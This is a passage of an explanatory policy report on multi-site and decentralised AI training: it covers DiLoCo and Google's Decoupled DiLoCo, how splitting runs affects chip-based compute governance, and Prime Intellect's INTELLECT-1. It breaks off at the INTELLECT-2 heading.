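# Governing AI training runs split across many sites and organisations

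## How a training run is split across sites, and what oversight has relied on

Multi-site training means training a single AI model on computers that are in different places and may belong to different owners. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Until a few years ago, developers trained such a model in one data centre, on thousands of specialised chips connected by very fast cables, and some still do. But by 2025 the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect more companies to spread a run over several data centres because that much power is hard to find in one place. Start-ups and volunteers spread runs because they own no large data centre and hope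 to rival those who do by pooling chips over the internet.

Governments have reason to care about both developments because many plans for overseeing AI begin with the chips. A building full of chips is hard to hide, and its owner is easy to identify and can switch it off. If the same run is spread across ten buildings, or a thousand spare machines in dozens of countries, whether any of this still holds depends on what the sites send each other, how often they send it, and what each site has at the end.

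### What happens in a training step

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the search for good values. It usually starts from random ones and improves them in small steps, hundreds of thousands of steps for a large model. In each step the chips take a batch of text and run it through the model, which yields a guess at every next token (a word or a piece of one). This is the forward pass. A formula, the loss, scores how far the guesses fell from the real text. The chips then work backwards through the model and compute the gradient, which contains one number for every weight: how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Last, a rule called the optimiser uses the gradient to shift the weights. In its simplest form, with θ for the weights, x for the batch, f for the loss and γ for a small step size, the rule is

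θ ← θ − γ ∇f(θ, x)

and the next step begins from the new θ.

No single chip could train a large model in a reasonable time, and few could even hold one in memory, so operators divide the work among many chips. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, names data parallelism and pipeline parallelism as the main ways to divide it when the machines are far apart.

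With data parallelism, each site (a physical pool of chips taking part in the run) holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Because the sites process different text, they compute different gradients. If each site applied only its own gradient, the copies would diverge and the project would end up with several poorly trained models. So the sites average their gradients after every step, and all apply the same average.

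With pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the model's layers, which process text in order. One site runs the first few layers and sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the site with the next few. Gradients then travel in the opposite direction. A site needs memory only for its own layers, so a machine too small for the whole model can still take part. The method suits larger models better. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, so the chips spend relatively less time waiting. However, the sites must exchange data within every step, and if one drops out, training cannot continue unless another site holds the same layers.

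The first difference a regulator would notice is how much of the model each site holds. Under data parallelism every site has all the weights and its operator could keep a copy, whereas under pipeline parallelism no site needs more than a slice of them. Some projects have built on this with partial-parameter methods, in which each site holds, trains or exchanges only part of the model.

Either way, chips sit idle while they wait for data. In an example of data parallelism from Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes 4 seconds to process and the exchange takes 1 second on a data centre's internal network. The chips are then idle for a fifth of the time, which is wasteful but tolerable. Over the public internet the same exchange might take 60 seconds, so the chips would compute for only 4 seconds out of every 64, or 6.25 per cent of the time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in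 AI, considered the extreme case of training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, in this way over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. It calculated that the run would take about 5,000 years.

### DiLoCo: exchanging once in hundreds of steps

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind showed that the sites could exchange far less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it contacts the others, and many later multi-site projects start from their method. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. Let M be the number of sites, θ the shared weights and θₘ the copy at site m. A round then goes like this:

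1. Every site loads the shared weights: θₘ ← θ.
2. Each site takes an ordinary training step on a batch xₘ from its own share of the data: θₘ ← InnerOpt(θₘ, ∇f(θₘ, xₘ)). It repeats this H times and exchanges nothing in between. These are the local steps. InnerOpt, the inner optimiser, is AdamW, a standard choice for language models.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference, its update: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
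4. The updates are merged into their average: Δ = (1/M) Σₘ Δₘ.
5. A second rule, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the shared weights: θ ← OuterOpt(θ, Δ).
6. The new θ goes back to all sites and the next round begins. After T rounds each site has taken T × H local steps.

If the outer optimiser only subtracted Δ, the new shared weights would be the average of the sites' weights. This is federated averaging, an older technique for training on mobile phones without collecting their owners' data. Douillard and colleagues tried it and got poor results. They got the best results with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one, scaling each outer step by 0.7 and setting the momentum to 0.9. The literature often calls Δₘ a pseudo-gradient because the outer optimiser treats it as a gradient. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point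 out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that it is not, in general, the gradient of any function. The case for the method therefore rests more on experiments than on theory.

The formulas leave open who carries out step 4. One server can collect all the updates and average them, or the sites can add them up among themselves, passing partial sums along until every site has the result. Both arrangements produce the same model, but only the first has a central machine whose owner could refuse an update or halt the merging. In the original version, all sites must finish their H steps before any merging starts. Later variants merge asynchronously, so a fast site need not wait for a slow one.

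For a model with 10 billion weights at 32 bits (4 bytes) each, a site sends 40 gigabytes per exchange. Ordinary data parallelism requires an exchange at every step, so 500 steps come to 20,000 gigabytes. With H = 500, the site sends one update for all 500 steps, and rounding each number to 8 bits reduces that update to 10 gigabytes. This cuts the total by a factor of 2,000 (500 from less frequent exchanges times 4 from rounding). On the home connection of 60 megabits a second, the upload takes about 22 minutes instead of a month. Developers have reduced the data further. Epoch AI describes experiments with 4-bit updates, and techniques in which a site sends only the largest changes and saves the small ones for a later round.

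In the example with the 60-second exchange, synchronising every 500 steps means one exchange about every 33 minutes, which keeps the chips busy over 97 per cent of the time. Charles and colleagues simulated the same effect for much larger models. For a model with 405 billion weights, keeping the chips busy half the time requires a link between sites of 126.5 gigabits a second if they exchange at every step, but only 0.7 gigabits a second if they exchange every 300 steps.

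### What the saving costs

In the original DiLoCo experiment, averaging only after every 500 steps of separate training produced a better model than averaging at every step. Douillard and colleagues took a small model of 150 million weights that had already gone through 24,000 steps of ordinary training, and trained it further at eight sites for 128 rounds of 500 local steps. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary training with an eight times larger batch, which used the same amount of computation and exchanged data at every step, reached 15.30. A third run, which also used the same total computation but took eight times as many steps one after another, reached 14.72 and took eight times as long. DiLoCo thus saves time and network capacity, but a developer at a single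 site who was willing to wait could have used the same computation to train a better model.

The same team then tested worse conditions. When each site had a 50 per cent chance of failing to deliver its update in any round, perplexity rose by only 2.1 per cent. When the number of sites doubled or halved partway through the run, the final quality depended on the total computation and hardly on when it was done. This helps engineers, because machines fail and rented ones can become unavailable. It also means that unplugging one site, or perhaps even half of them, would not stop such a run.

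These models were tiny by industry standards, with at most 400 million weights, and adding sites beyond eight brought little further gain. Charles and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison systematically on models from 35 million to 10 billion weights, mostly with H = 30. Using more copies generally raised the loss, but this penalty shrank as the models grew. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9 per cent higher than with ordinary data parallelism for the smallest model and 1.1 per cent higher at 2.4 billion weights. Two copies did slightly better than ordinary training from 2.4 billion weights upwards. Four copies were still 0.3 per cent worse at 10 billion weights, the largest size tested, and eight copies were not tried at that size.

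A per cent or two sounds negligible, but loss falls so slowly with added computation that winning it back is costly. Epoch AI reads the results as meaning that going from one copy to eight wastes about as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data allows a rough check. With N for the number of weights, it is

L ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

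Training with eight copies of the model instead of one raises the loss by 2.4 per cent. Bringing the loss back down requires about 1.28 times as many weights. The training recipe uses 20 tokens of text per weight, so computation grows with the square of the number of weights, and the run needs about 1.6 times as much of it. This is close to Epoch's figure. Both figures use single-copy DiLoCo as the baseline, however, and it performed slightly better than ordinary training, so the penalty is smaller relative to what most developers do today.

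Epoch AI also extends the trend to 10,000 sites and estimates that training would take six times the computation. This is a guess, because the scaling study stopped at eight copies and nobody has measurements at that scale. If it is roughly right, a large volunteer network would be inefficient but could still work, and a company with four or five big data centres would need very little extra computation.

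### Why regulators looked to chips

Computing power, or compute, is one of three technical ingredients of an AI model, along with data and algorithms. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the one a government can get hold of. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm, or the weights of a finished model, at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects in limited supply, and while one person uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. The paper derives four useful properties from this.

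Compute is detectable. When the paper appeared, a leading AI supercomputer had tens of thousands of chips, and a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading chip at the time, needed more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Such a machine sits in a building the size of several football fields, with permits and a power contract. Compute is also excludable, because whoever has the chips can stop others from using them or shut them off. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips, look up their speed and estimate how large a model they could train in a given time. Its supply chain is also concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

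Sastry and colleagues hoped that governments could use these properties to see who is building what, steer compute towards beneficial projects and enforce rules. They acknowledged that satellite images may reveal a data centre but not what runs inside it. An inspector needs the owner's cooperation to find that out.

Detectability depends most heavily on the assumption that training happens at one large site. Sastry and colleagues concede that training across many data centres could undermine it, and say that large data centres are easier to govern because they are easier to find, cost more to build, are less common and are more likely to host a large run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also relied on the assumption. Owners had to report a computing cluster only if it had a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, had links of more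 than 100 gigabits a second between its chips, and was in a single data centre. At the chip speed that Sastry and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper, 10²⁰ operations a second is about 100,000 H100s. Five sites with 40,000 H100s each would have had twice that capacity between them, but none would have met the criteria.

A site with 40,000 chips is hard to hide because it draws tens of megawatts and has an address. If a company splits a run among several such sites, an inspector can find all of them and only has to learn that they are working on the same run. Inspectors can no longer count on finding the sites when each one is small, such as a rack in a university basement or a gaming computer at home.

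Chips remain excludable when a run is split across sites, because each operator can still withdraw its own machines. But the power to exclude is divided among the operators, so a government may need to reach many of them, under several legal systems, to exclude a person from the whole run or to end it. Chips also remain quantifiable, since those at each site can still be counted, but perhaps nobody is in a position to add up the total for the run. A developer who wants to stay below a legal limit might split a run for exactly that reason, a practice known as compute structuring.

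The supply chain is the property that depends least on geography, since a chip comes from the same factory wherever it ends up. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to stay relevant, partly because training with less communication does not need less compute. Consumer hardware leaves a gap here too. Sastry and colleagues recommended excluding it from any controls to protect privacy. The exclusion carried little risk if, as they believed in early 2024, it was technically infeasible to train large models by linking masses of gaming chips over the internet.

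Epoch AI took a different view at the end of 2025. It judged that training over the internet at the scale of the leading models was technically feasible, and that the obstacle was a lack of chips. The largest such runs until then had used about a thousandth of the computation used for the biggest models, and the institute did not expect them to catch up this decade. The old assumption is therefore weaker in two ways. Leading companies already train across several sites, though each site is large enough to find. Internet projects use sites that are hard to find, but their models are so far much smaller.

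### Distributed and decentralised

Those two cases need separate names, and the literature does not supply them reliably. "Distributed training" used to mean any training on more than one chip, which today covers every large model. Kryś and colleagues propose to reserve it for training across physically distant pools of compute with a central entity in charge. "Decentralised training" would then mean training on compute that a community contributes, without a central coordinating entity. They arrange the possibilities in a grid, with the number of parties on one side and the number of locations on the other:

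| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised: Grok 3 (xAI) | Distributed: GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| Many parties | Multi-party centralised: hypothetical | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect and outside contributors) |

Many writers ignore the distinction, as its inventors acknowledge. Dong and colleagues call both kinds decentralised, then separate "community-driven" decentralisation from "organizational" decentralisation, in which a large company or government links its own data centres. Epoch AI also uses "decentralized" for both. Readers of a policy paper have to check which one the writer means, because a rule that suits a company with five data centres may be useless against a network of volunteers.

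The proposed terms are worth keeping, but the grid and the definitions use different criteria. The grid is based on the number of parties and places, while the definitions depend on whether somebody is in charge. INTELLECT-1 is in the decentralised corner because many contributors in many places supplied the chips, yet a start-up, Prime Intellect, organised the run. Kryś and colleagues write that no training protocol had become fully decentralised by 2025. They distinguish two ways a network can keep a centre: it may send all updates through one server, or it may have an organisation that assigns work to the machines and monitors them. A project can drop one and keep the other. It therefore makes sense to call training decentralised if it uses compute from many parties and aims to have no central coordinating body, and to assess separately how far it has achieved that aim. Consortium training,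 in which named institutions pool their compute, data or updates under an agreement, fits neither label.

When one company trains a model in its own building, the company controls every part of the run and there is little to disentangle. Once the run spreads, control can come apart into pieces that different people hold. Five questions bring the pieces to light:

- Who admits participants? A company that links its own data centres has nobody to admit. An internet project may pick its contributors or let anyone join, and in the peer-to-peer designs that Kryś and colleagues describe, a newcomer needs no approval at all, since the other machines check its work by cryptographic means.
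- Who merges the updates? Whoever controls the averaging can leave a site out, and so has a say in what the model learns. If the sites average among themselves, this power may belong to nobody in particular.
- Who holds the weights? In DiLoCo every site receives the complete model at the start of each round. An operator who leaves halfway can take along everything the group has trained so far.
- Who can stop the run? Any operator can withdraw its own chips, but DiLoCo tolerates missing sites, so ending the run takes control over the merging or over a large share of the participants.
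- Who answers for the model in law? The EU's AI Act, for instance, places its duties on the "provider", the party that puts a model on the market, and a network of contributors with no company at its head may not have an obvious one.

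## One company, several data centres: Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

A company that trains a model across its own data centres keeps nearly all the control it would have in one building. It plans the run, merges the updates and owns the result. The split still matters to an overseer because no single building contains the whole run, and the newest methods let training continue when one building goes offline.

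### Why companies split a run

Power is the main reason for a company to split a training run across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* starts from a projection that training clusters will draw 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. The head of NextEra, the country's biggest utility, has said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Grid operators need over 55 months to process a request for more than 200 megawatts. Utilities also hesitate to build lines for one huge customer that may go bankrupt. They would rather sign smaller contracts in several regions, where they could more easily find other buyers if a customer failed. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* also cites cooling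 and floor space as limits.

Epoch nevertheless expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can find the power for it, because links between sites can fail, the software becomes more complicated, and every site needs its own permits. It expects companies to favour a network only above about 10 gigawatts, with sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

### What the large laboratories have done

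Companies have published little about the training runs they have already split across sites. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, but the number of sites and the distance between them are not public. For Gemini 2.5, Google divided each batch of training data among several neighbouring buildings. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four buildings, based on the probable size of the run and the speed of Google's chips.

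Even less is public about OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Kryś and colleagues class as a distributed run. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that the actions of Microsoft and OpenAI suggested they had worked out how to train across data centres. His indirect evidence was that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its sites. Microsoft has also described a network of large data centres, including its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, meant for training across distant regions.

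Network suppliers disclose more because they have products to sell. Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. In July 2026 DriveNets (2026) announced that its equipment had joined two clusters, 52 miles apart, into what it calls a single supercluster. The company says the link carries 111.2 terabits a second with a delay of 0.9 milliseconds. It explains that training traffic comes in a few enormous synchronised bursts, and if the network cannot absorb them, chips at both sites sit idle.

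Those bursts are typical of ordinary data parallelism, which Google used for Gemini 2.5. This method needs very high-bandwidth links between sites. It also makes every site wait for the slowest at each step, so a fault at one site can stop the others.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

In April 2026, Google published a method that removes the need for sites to wait for one another before merging their updates. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) addresses chip failures at least as much as distance. If each chip fails once a year, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds, and in the worst case each failure halts all the chips. The original DiLoCo does not solve this, because its sites still have to wait for one another.

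In the new version, the chips form groups called learners. Each learner has a full copy of the model and may fill a data centre or only part of one. A separate program, the syncer, keeps the shared weights and merges the learners' updates. With the settings from the experiments, training proceeds as follows:

1. The software cuts the weights into 24 fragments of roughly equal size. Every learner holds all 24 and trains on its own share of the data. For each fragment, it counts the steps it has taken and the tokens it has processed since it last received a new version.
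2. After each step, a learner sends these counts to the syncer and carries on without waiting for a reply.
3. At every step one fragment is due for merging, so each fragment has its turn once in 24 steps. The syncer waits until at least K learners have reported. This minimum is the quorum, and most of the experiments set K to 1.
4. The syncer then waits a little longer if it can, so that slower learners can still take part. Gathering and merging may take two training steps in all. The spare time is therefore 2 × (step time) − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge), and the extra wait, or grace window, uses up part of it.
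5. The syncer fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported and leaves out the rest. It gives each learner's update the weight w = tokens × (tokens / steps).
6. It merges the updates, applies the outer optimiser and sends out the new fragment. Each learner overwrites its own version as soon as the new one arrives.

The formula in step 5 gives more weight to learners that did more work. A learner that took half as many steps as its peers, with the same number of tokens in each, gets half their weight. A learner that took as many steps as its peers but lost half its chips, and so processed half the tokens in each step, gets a quarter. The reasoning is that a step on more text gives a better estimate of the right direction.

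The merging in step 6 is not a plain average. The team found that the updates of different learners are almost at right angles to one another, so the average of M equally long updates is only about 1/√M as long. With eight learners that is 35 per cent, and with sixteen it is 25. The outer optimiser would need new settings whenever the number of learners changed. The syncer therefore averages lengths and directions separately (v̂ₘ is the update Δₘ scaled to length 1):

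Δ = (average of the lengths ‖Δₘ‖) × (average of the directions v̂ₘ, scaled back to length 1)

The result has about the same length whether four or sixteen learners report, which makes it easier to add or remove learners during a run.

A learner that stalls briefly resumes with slightly old weights, and the normal exchange brings it up to date. A learner that has been away for a long time, or has just joined, copies the complete model and its optimiser's internal state from another learner. While waiting for the copy, it stores the fragments that the syncer sends. It applies them once the copy arrives, then starts training. The other learners keep training throughout.

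### What Google simulated and what it ran

Two of the three comparisons in Google's announcement come from simulations. One concerns useful time, the share of the chips' time that goes into training. The team simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average and takes the chips grouped with it out of action. It chose the failure rate and the cluster sizes arbitrarily, and got these results:

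| | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group that halts when a chip fails | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One group that can continue with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The announcement, Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), compares 88 per cent with 27 per cent. The lower figure is for a run that cannot drop broken chips and continue on the rest, though Google's Gemini team had already described a way to do this in 2025. Compared with a run that uses that method, the gain is from 58 to 88 per cent, which is still large because a run would need about a third less time.

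The announcement also states that eight data centres need links of 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. In the simulation, that capacity keeps chips busy 95 per cent of the time for a model with 5 billion weights and steps of one second. Rounding the updates to 4 bits accounts for a factor of four in the reduction. Without it, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits a second, a sixtieth of what data parallelism needs. There is little room to round further, because when the team trained a small model, the loss rose by 0.09 per cent with 4-bit updates and by 32 per cent with 2-bit updates.

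To test whether constant failures harm the model, the team trained real models while a script removed and restored chips to match the simulated failures. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens with eight learners and the failure rate of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests and 58.6 on tests with images. A comparison model trained with data parallelism at the same failure rate scored 69.7 and 59.4. The gaps were larger after a round of fine-tuning, when the Decoupled DiLoCo model was compared with a data-parallel model trained without failures. It scored 18.3 against 21.4 on a knowledge test, and 28.7 against 23.8 on a mathematics test. Because the differences go in both directions, they look more like noise than harm caused by the failures.

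Douillard, Rush and colleagues also compared the two methods without failures at 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, and report equal performance at every size. The text results support this, but on images Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower at all three sizes, though a 2-billion-weight model trained on far more text and images came out ahead. Leading models are many times larger, and how well the method works at their size is not public.

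The real long-distance test used a model with 12 billion weights and eight learners: one in the American Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which Douillard describes as within reach of existing connections between data centres. Training ran at about the speed of the same setup in a single data centre, while data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The announcement describes this as a speed-up of over 20 times, but the paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large data-parallel run would have arranged for more bandwidth. The comparison with the single data centre is more informative, and it supports the claim that distance adds almost no time to training with this method.

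Another experiment mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run. The slowest learners lagged 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the team added further random differences in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, they did so 100 per cent of the time, but the average score on images fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer often merged the work of a single learner. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy. A run can therefore continue with one learner, but good results depend on the syncer merging work from several learners most of the time.

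The team also added learners partway through a run to simulate data centres with spare capacity at night. The run had a base of four learners, with extra ones present for half of the total computation. With up to twelve extra learners, the run finished in 62 per cent of the original time and the scores hardly changed. Data parallelism took 80 per cent of the original time with the same number of extra learners, and saved no time when the number of learners only doubled. A company therefore has good reason to let the set of sites change from day to day, so a list of sites drawn up at the start of a run may soon be wrong.

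### Who controls the run

Google decides which learners take part, and its syncer merges their work, but the method does not require Google to own the buildings. AI companies often train on other firms' hardware. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically relied on larger partners to build data centres for them, and WhiteFiber, an infrastructure provider, owns the clusters in the DriveNets project. In such cases the site's operator controls electricity and physical access, while the coordinator decides what the chips compute.

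The sites could also be in different countries. Light in a fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a message takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres. Decoupled DiLoCo allows two training steps for each exchange, so this delay would not prevent a run across borders. Such a run would have to comply with export rules and obtain local permits. Google's test stayed within the United States.

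Every learner holds the complete weights, and so does the syncer. An operator who copies the memory of one site gets a usable model, with some parts at most a few dozen steps out of date. The recovery procedure also requires learners to send the whole model to a learner that joins. A company that trains a valuable model across eight sites must therefore guard at least eight places against theft, and if some are abroad, a foreign government may have legal power over them.

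The company can end the run whenever it likes, but anyone else would find this difficult. Closing one of eight equal sites removes an eighth of the computing capacity, so the remaining work takes about 14 per cent longer. With a quorum of one, the run could in principle continue after seven closures, although very slowly.

Shutting down the syncer would not stop the run, even though all merging goes through it. The learners never wait for it, so they would keep training separately. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, without AI chips, and takes far less computation and memory than any learner, so the company could put it in an unremarkable server room and restart it elsewhere from a saved copy. To stop the run, a regulator has to give the company an order, which only works if the company has people or assets within the regulator's reach.

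The company is also the obvious party to hold legally responsible, because it plans the run and keeps the model. The operator of a rented site has less to do with the result and may know only that a customer is using its chips.

### What an inspector learns at one site

When a training run uses ordinary data parallelism across several buildings, switching off one building would make the others stop or slow down, giving an inspector rough proof that they belong to the same run. This test fails when the learners are independent, because the other sites carry on as before.

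An inspector who visited a single site could still test the model's capabilities, because each site holds the full model. The inspector could also examine that site's share of the training data and the count of tokens processed there. The site would not have the other sites' data or the total amount of computation, and legal duties may depend on that total.

Google's software keeps records that would help inspectors if the company were honest. Each learner and the syncer keep a vector clock, a list with one entry per participant that records how far each had progressed when it last reported. From the list at one site, an inspector could read how many learners the run has and roughly how many steps each has taken, but not how many chips each uses or where they are. Google's engineers built the clocks to keep saved copies consistent. A rule could require similar records, but they would not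 be a sufficient safeguard, because a company that wanted to mislead inspectors could alter them or write software that works without them.

Asynchrony makes it harder to establish afterwards how a model was trained. Each merge includes only the learners whose reports arrive in time, which depends on network delays and broken chips. Two runs with the same code, data and sites will therefore end with different weights. Suppose the finished model has a dangerous flaw, and investigators suspect that someone at one site tampered with the data. If they repeat the training and get a different model, that isn't evidence of tampering, because the weights would differ even if nobody had tampered.

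Douillard, Rush and colleagues solved this problem for debugging and controlled experiments. During training, the system records an event tape with the vector clocks, the number of tokens each learner processed, and every failure and recovery. The tape makes it possible to repeat the run with the same learners in every merge and get weights that are identical to the last bit. Investigators could also try to trace a flaw to a site by replaying the run once in full and once without that site, to see whether the flaw disappears. The answer would be approximate, since removing one site changes everything the others learn afterwards. A full replay takes as much computation as the original run, and it also requires the code, the starting weights and every site's data, none of which is on the tape. Only the company is likely to have all of this, so a regulator who wants to trace a model's properties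 to a site has to require the records before the run begins.

### Whether large linked sites can hide

All of this assumes that the authorities know where the sites are. Before Decoupled DiLoCo appeared, the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears of hidden sites were overstated. Even if the work is spread across sites, only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a leading model, and a government could follow their chip purchases. Cloud providers know which customers rent a lot of computing capacity, and could share that information to detect a customer who splits a run among several providers. Each site would still be too big to keep secret. Sites small enough to escape notice would need so much optical fibre to connect them that the construction would reveal them.

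Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt network that shows what such a system might look like. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data centre next to each one. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the data centres. Together they could train a model with 72 trillion weights in about 100 days, using 100 times the computation of Grok 4, the largest known training run when Epoch wrote.

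Epoch assumed ordinary data parallelism with an exchange after every step. Each step would take about 5 seconds, and the exchange should add no more than a quarter of a second. Distance is no obstacle, because signals need only 24 milliseconds to get around the ring, but the volume of data is enormous. Neighbouring sites would need a link of 6 petabits a second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Each link would take about 120 pairs of fibres. The whole network would cost some $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion for the buildings. Splitting a run at this scale is therefore affordable, but it would be hard to hide, because it would involve 23 construction sites, each with the power demand of a city, and trenches along the highways between them.

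Decoupled DiLoCo could remove the need to dig trenches for new fibre. At each step a learner exchanges one fragment, a twenty-fourth of the weights. For Epoch's model that is 3 trillion numbers, or 48 terabits at 16 bits each. Spread over a 5-second step, this requires about 10 terabits a second, and a single pair of fibres in Epoch's design carries 51. One pair could therefore replace 120, and a company might rent it in an existing cable instead of digging. This rough calculation assumes that the method works for a model thousands of times larger than any Google has tried it on. Models of the size Google did test don't need new fibre, since the 12-billion-weight run used the kind of links that data centres already have.

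Without the thick cables, an overseer also loses the best outside evidence that two sites are working together. Nobody would build a petabit link between two data centres for ordinary business, but traffic of a few gigabits a second could serve almost any purpose. Because the fragments are nearly equal in size, the traffic also flows evenly instead of in the bursts that DriveNets describes.

The largest runs would still be hard to hide because of the size of their sites. Ten gigawatts over 23 sites is more than 400 megawatts each, which would be conspicuous whatever the training method. Smaller runs are easier to hide. If a company spread a 25-megawatt cluster of 20,000 chips over sixteen sites, the largest number of learners in Google's experiments, each site would draw about 1.6 megawatts and be much harder to pick out from satellite images or power contracts. Epoch remarks in a footnote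 that very small data centres offer little advantage, "except perhaps for concealing them".

The training method does not affect the rest of Heim and Pilz's argument, which concerns ownership. Someone still has to buy or rent the 20,000 chips, and whoever supplies them can record the transaction. But most of the evidence then comes from paperwork instead of buildings and cables, so its value depends on how strong the record-keeping rules are and how willing companies and countries are to share the records. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers who want to avoid regulation may arrange their hardware to exploit these gaps. This is a remote concern for the large companies that train leading models today, since their sites are public knowledge. Outsiders cannot see which of those sites are training the same model, though, so a regulator has to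 rely on the company's own records for that.

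## A company coordinating outside contributors: INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, a start-up that wants to build open AI models on pooled computing power, asked outsiders to lend it machines for two of its language models, INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2. The contributors could join and leave during a run, and the company had no authority over the sites that housed their machines. But it wrote the software, chose the data and decided what to do with the finished models.

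### INTELLECT-1: a model trained from scratch on lent machines

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights, and Prime Intellect trained it on a trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024. The company invited anyone to contribute in its launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1* (2024), but in practice contributors supplied servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, so a home computer was of no use. Thirty contributors took part. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) thank companies such as Hugging Face and many people they name only by online handles. At most 14 servers ran at once, in up to eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia. Their 112 chips would fit in a single room, so the run was more notable for showing that the method works over the internet than for the amount of computing power it assembled.

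The team used DiLoCo, with each site training for 100 local steps, which took 38 minutes, and then exchanging updates rounded to 8 bits. The exchange took a median of 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds, or just under 8 minutes, when the run spanned all three continents. The chips were therefore computing for 96, 86 and 83 per cent of the time, respectively. The sites averaged their updates by passing partial sums around a ring, and a background program kept reordering the ring to avoid the slowest connections.

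The run had a central register of participants, although no central machine merged the updates. Every server sent the register a signal every two seconds, and the software dropped any server that sent none for six seconds. A new server copied the whole model from another participant while the rest of the run paused, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. Losing one server at a time did no harm, but when 4 of 12 dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model. In the original DiLoCo experiments, half of the updates could be lost in each round with little damage, so a live run may be more fragile than those results suggest.

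Lending a server did not in itself give a contributor a say in how the model was built. The company's team decided that educational web pages would make up 55 per cent of the training text and computer code 20 per cent. For the last fifth of the run, it raised the share of educational pages to 80 per cent, cut code to 10 per cent and dropped a collection of mathematical web pages. Together with Arcee AI, which had also lent computing power, it then fine-tuned the model in 16 separate runs, trained it further on human preferences in 8 more, and combined the best results. It published the weights, intermediate versions, data and software for anyone to use.

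INTELLECT-1 was an unremarkable model. Before fine-tuning, it scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, older models trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1 and 46.9. We can't tell from these scores how much training across distant sites reduced performance, because the models also differ in size and data, and the team did not train a second INTELLECT-1 at one site for comparison. Epoch AI estimates from the reported results that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computation, which would mean the reduction was small.

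The safeguards that Jaghouar and colleagues describe deal with machines that crash or stop responding. They would not have stopped a contributor who deliberately sent a harmful update, since every update counted equally in the average, so Prime Intellect had to trust the people it let in. An open network could instead have validators score each update before it counts, but for its next model the company gave outsiders a task that is easier to check.

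### INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning over slow links

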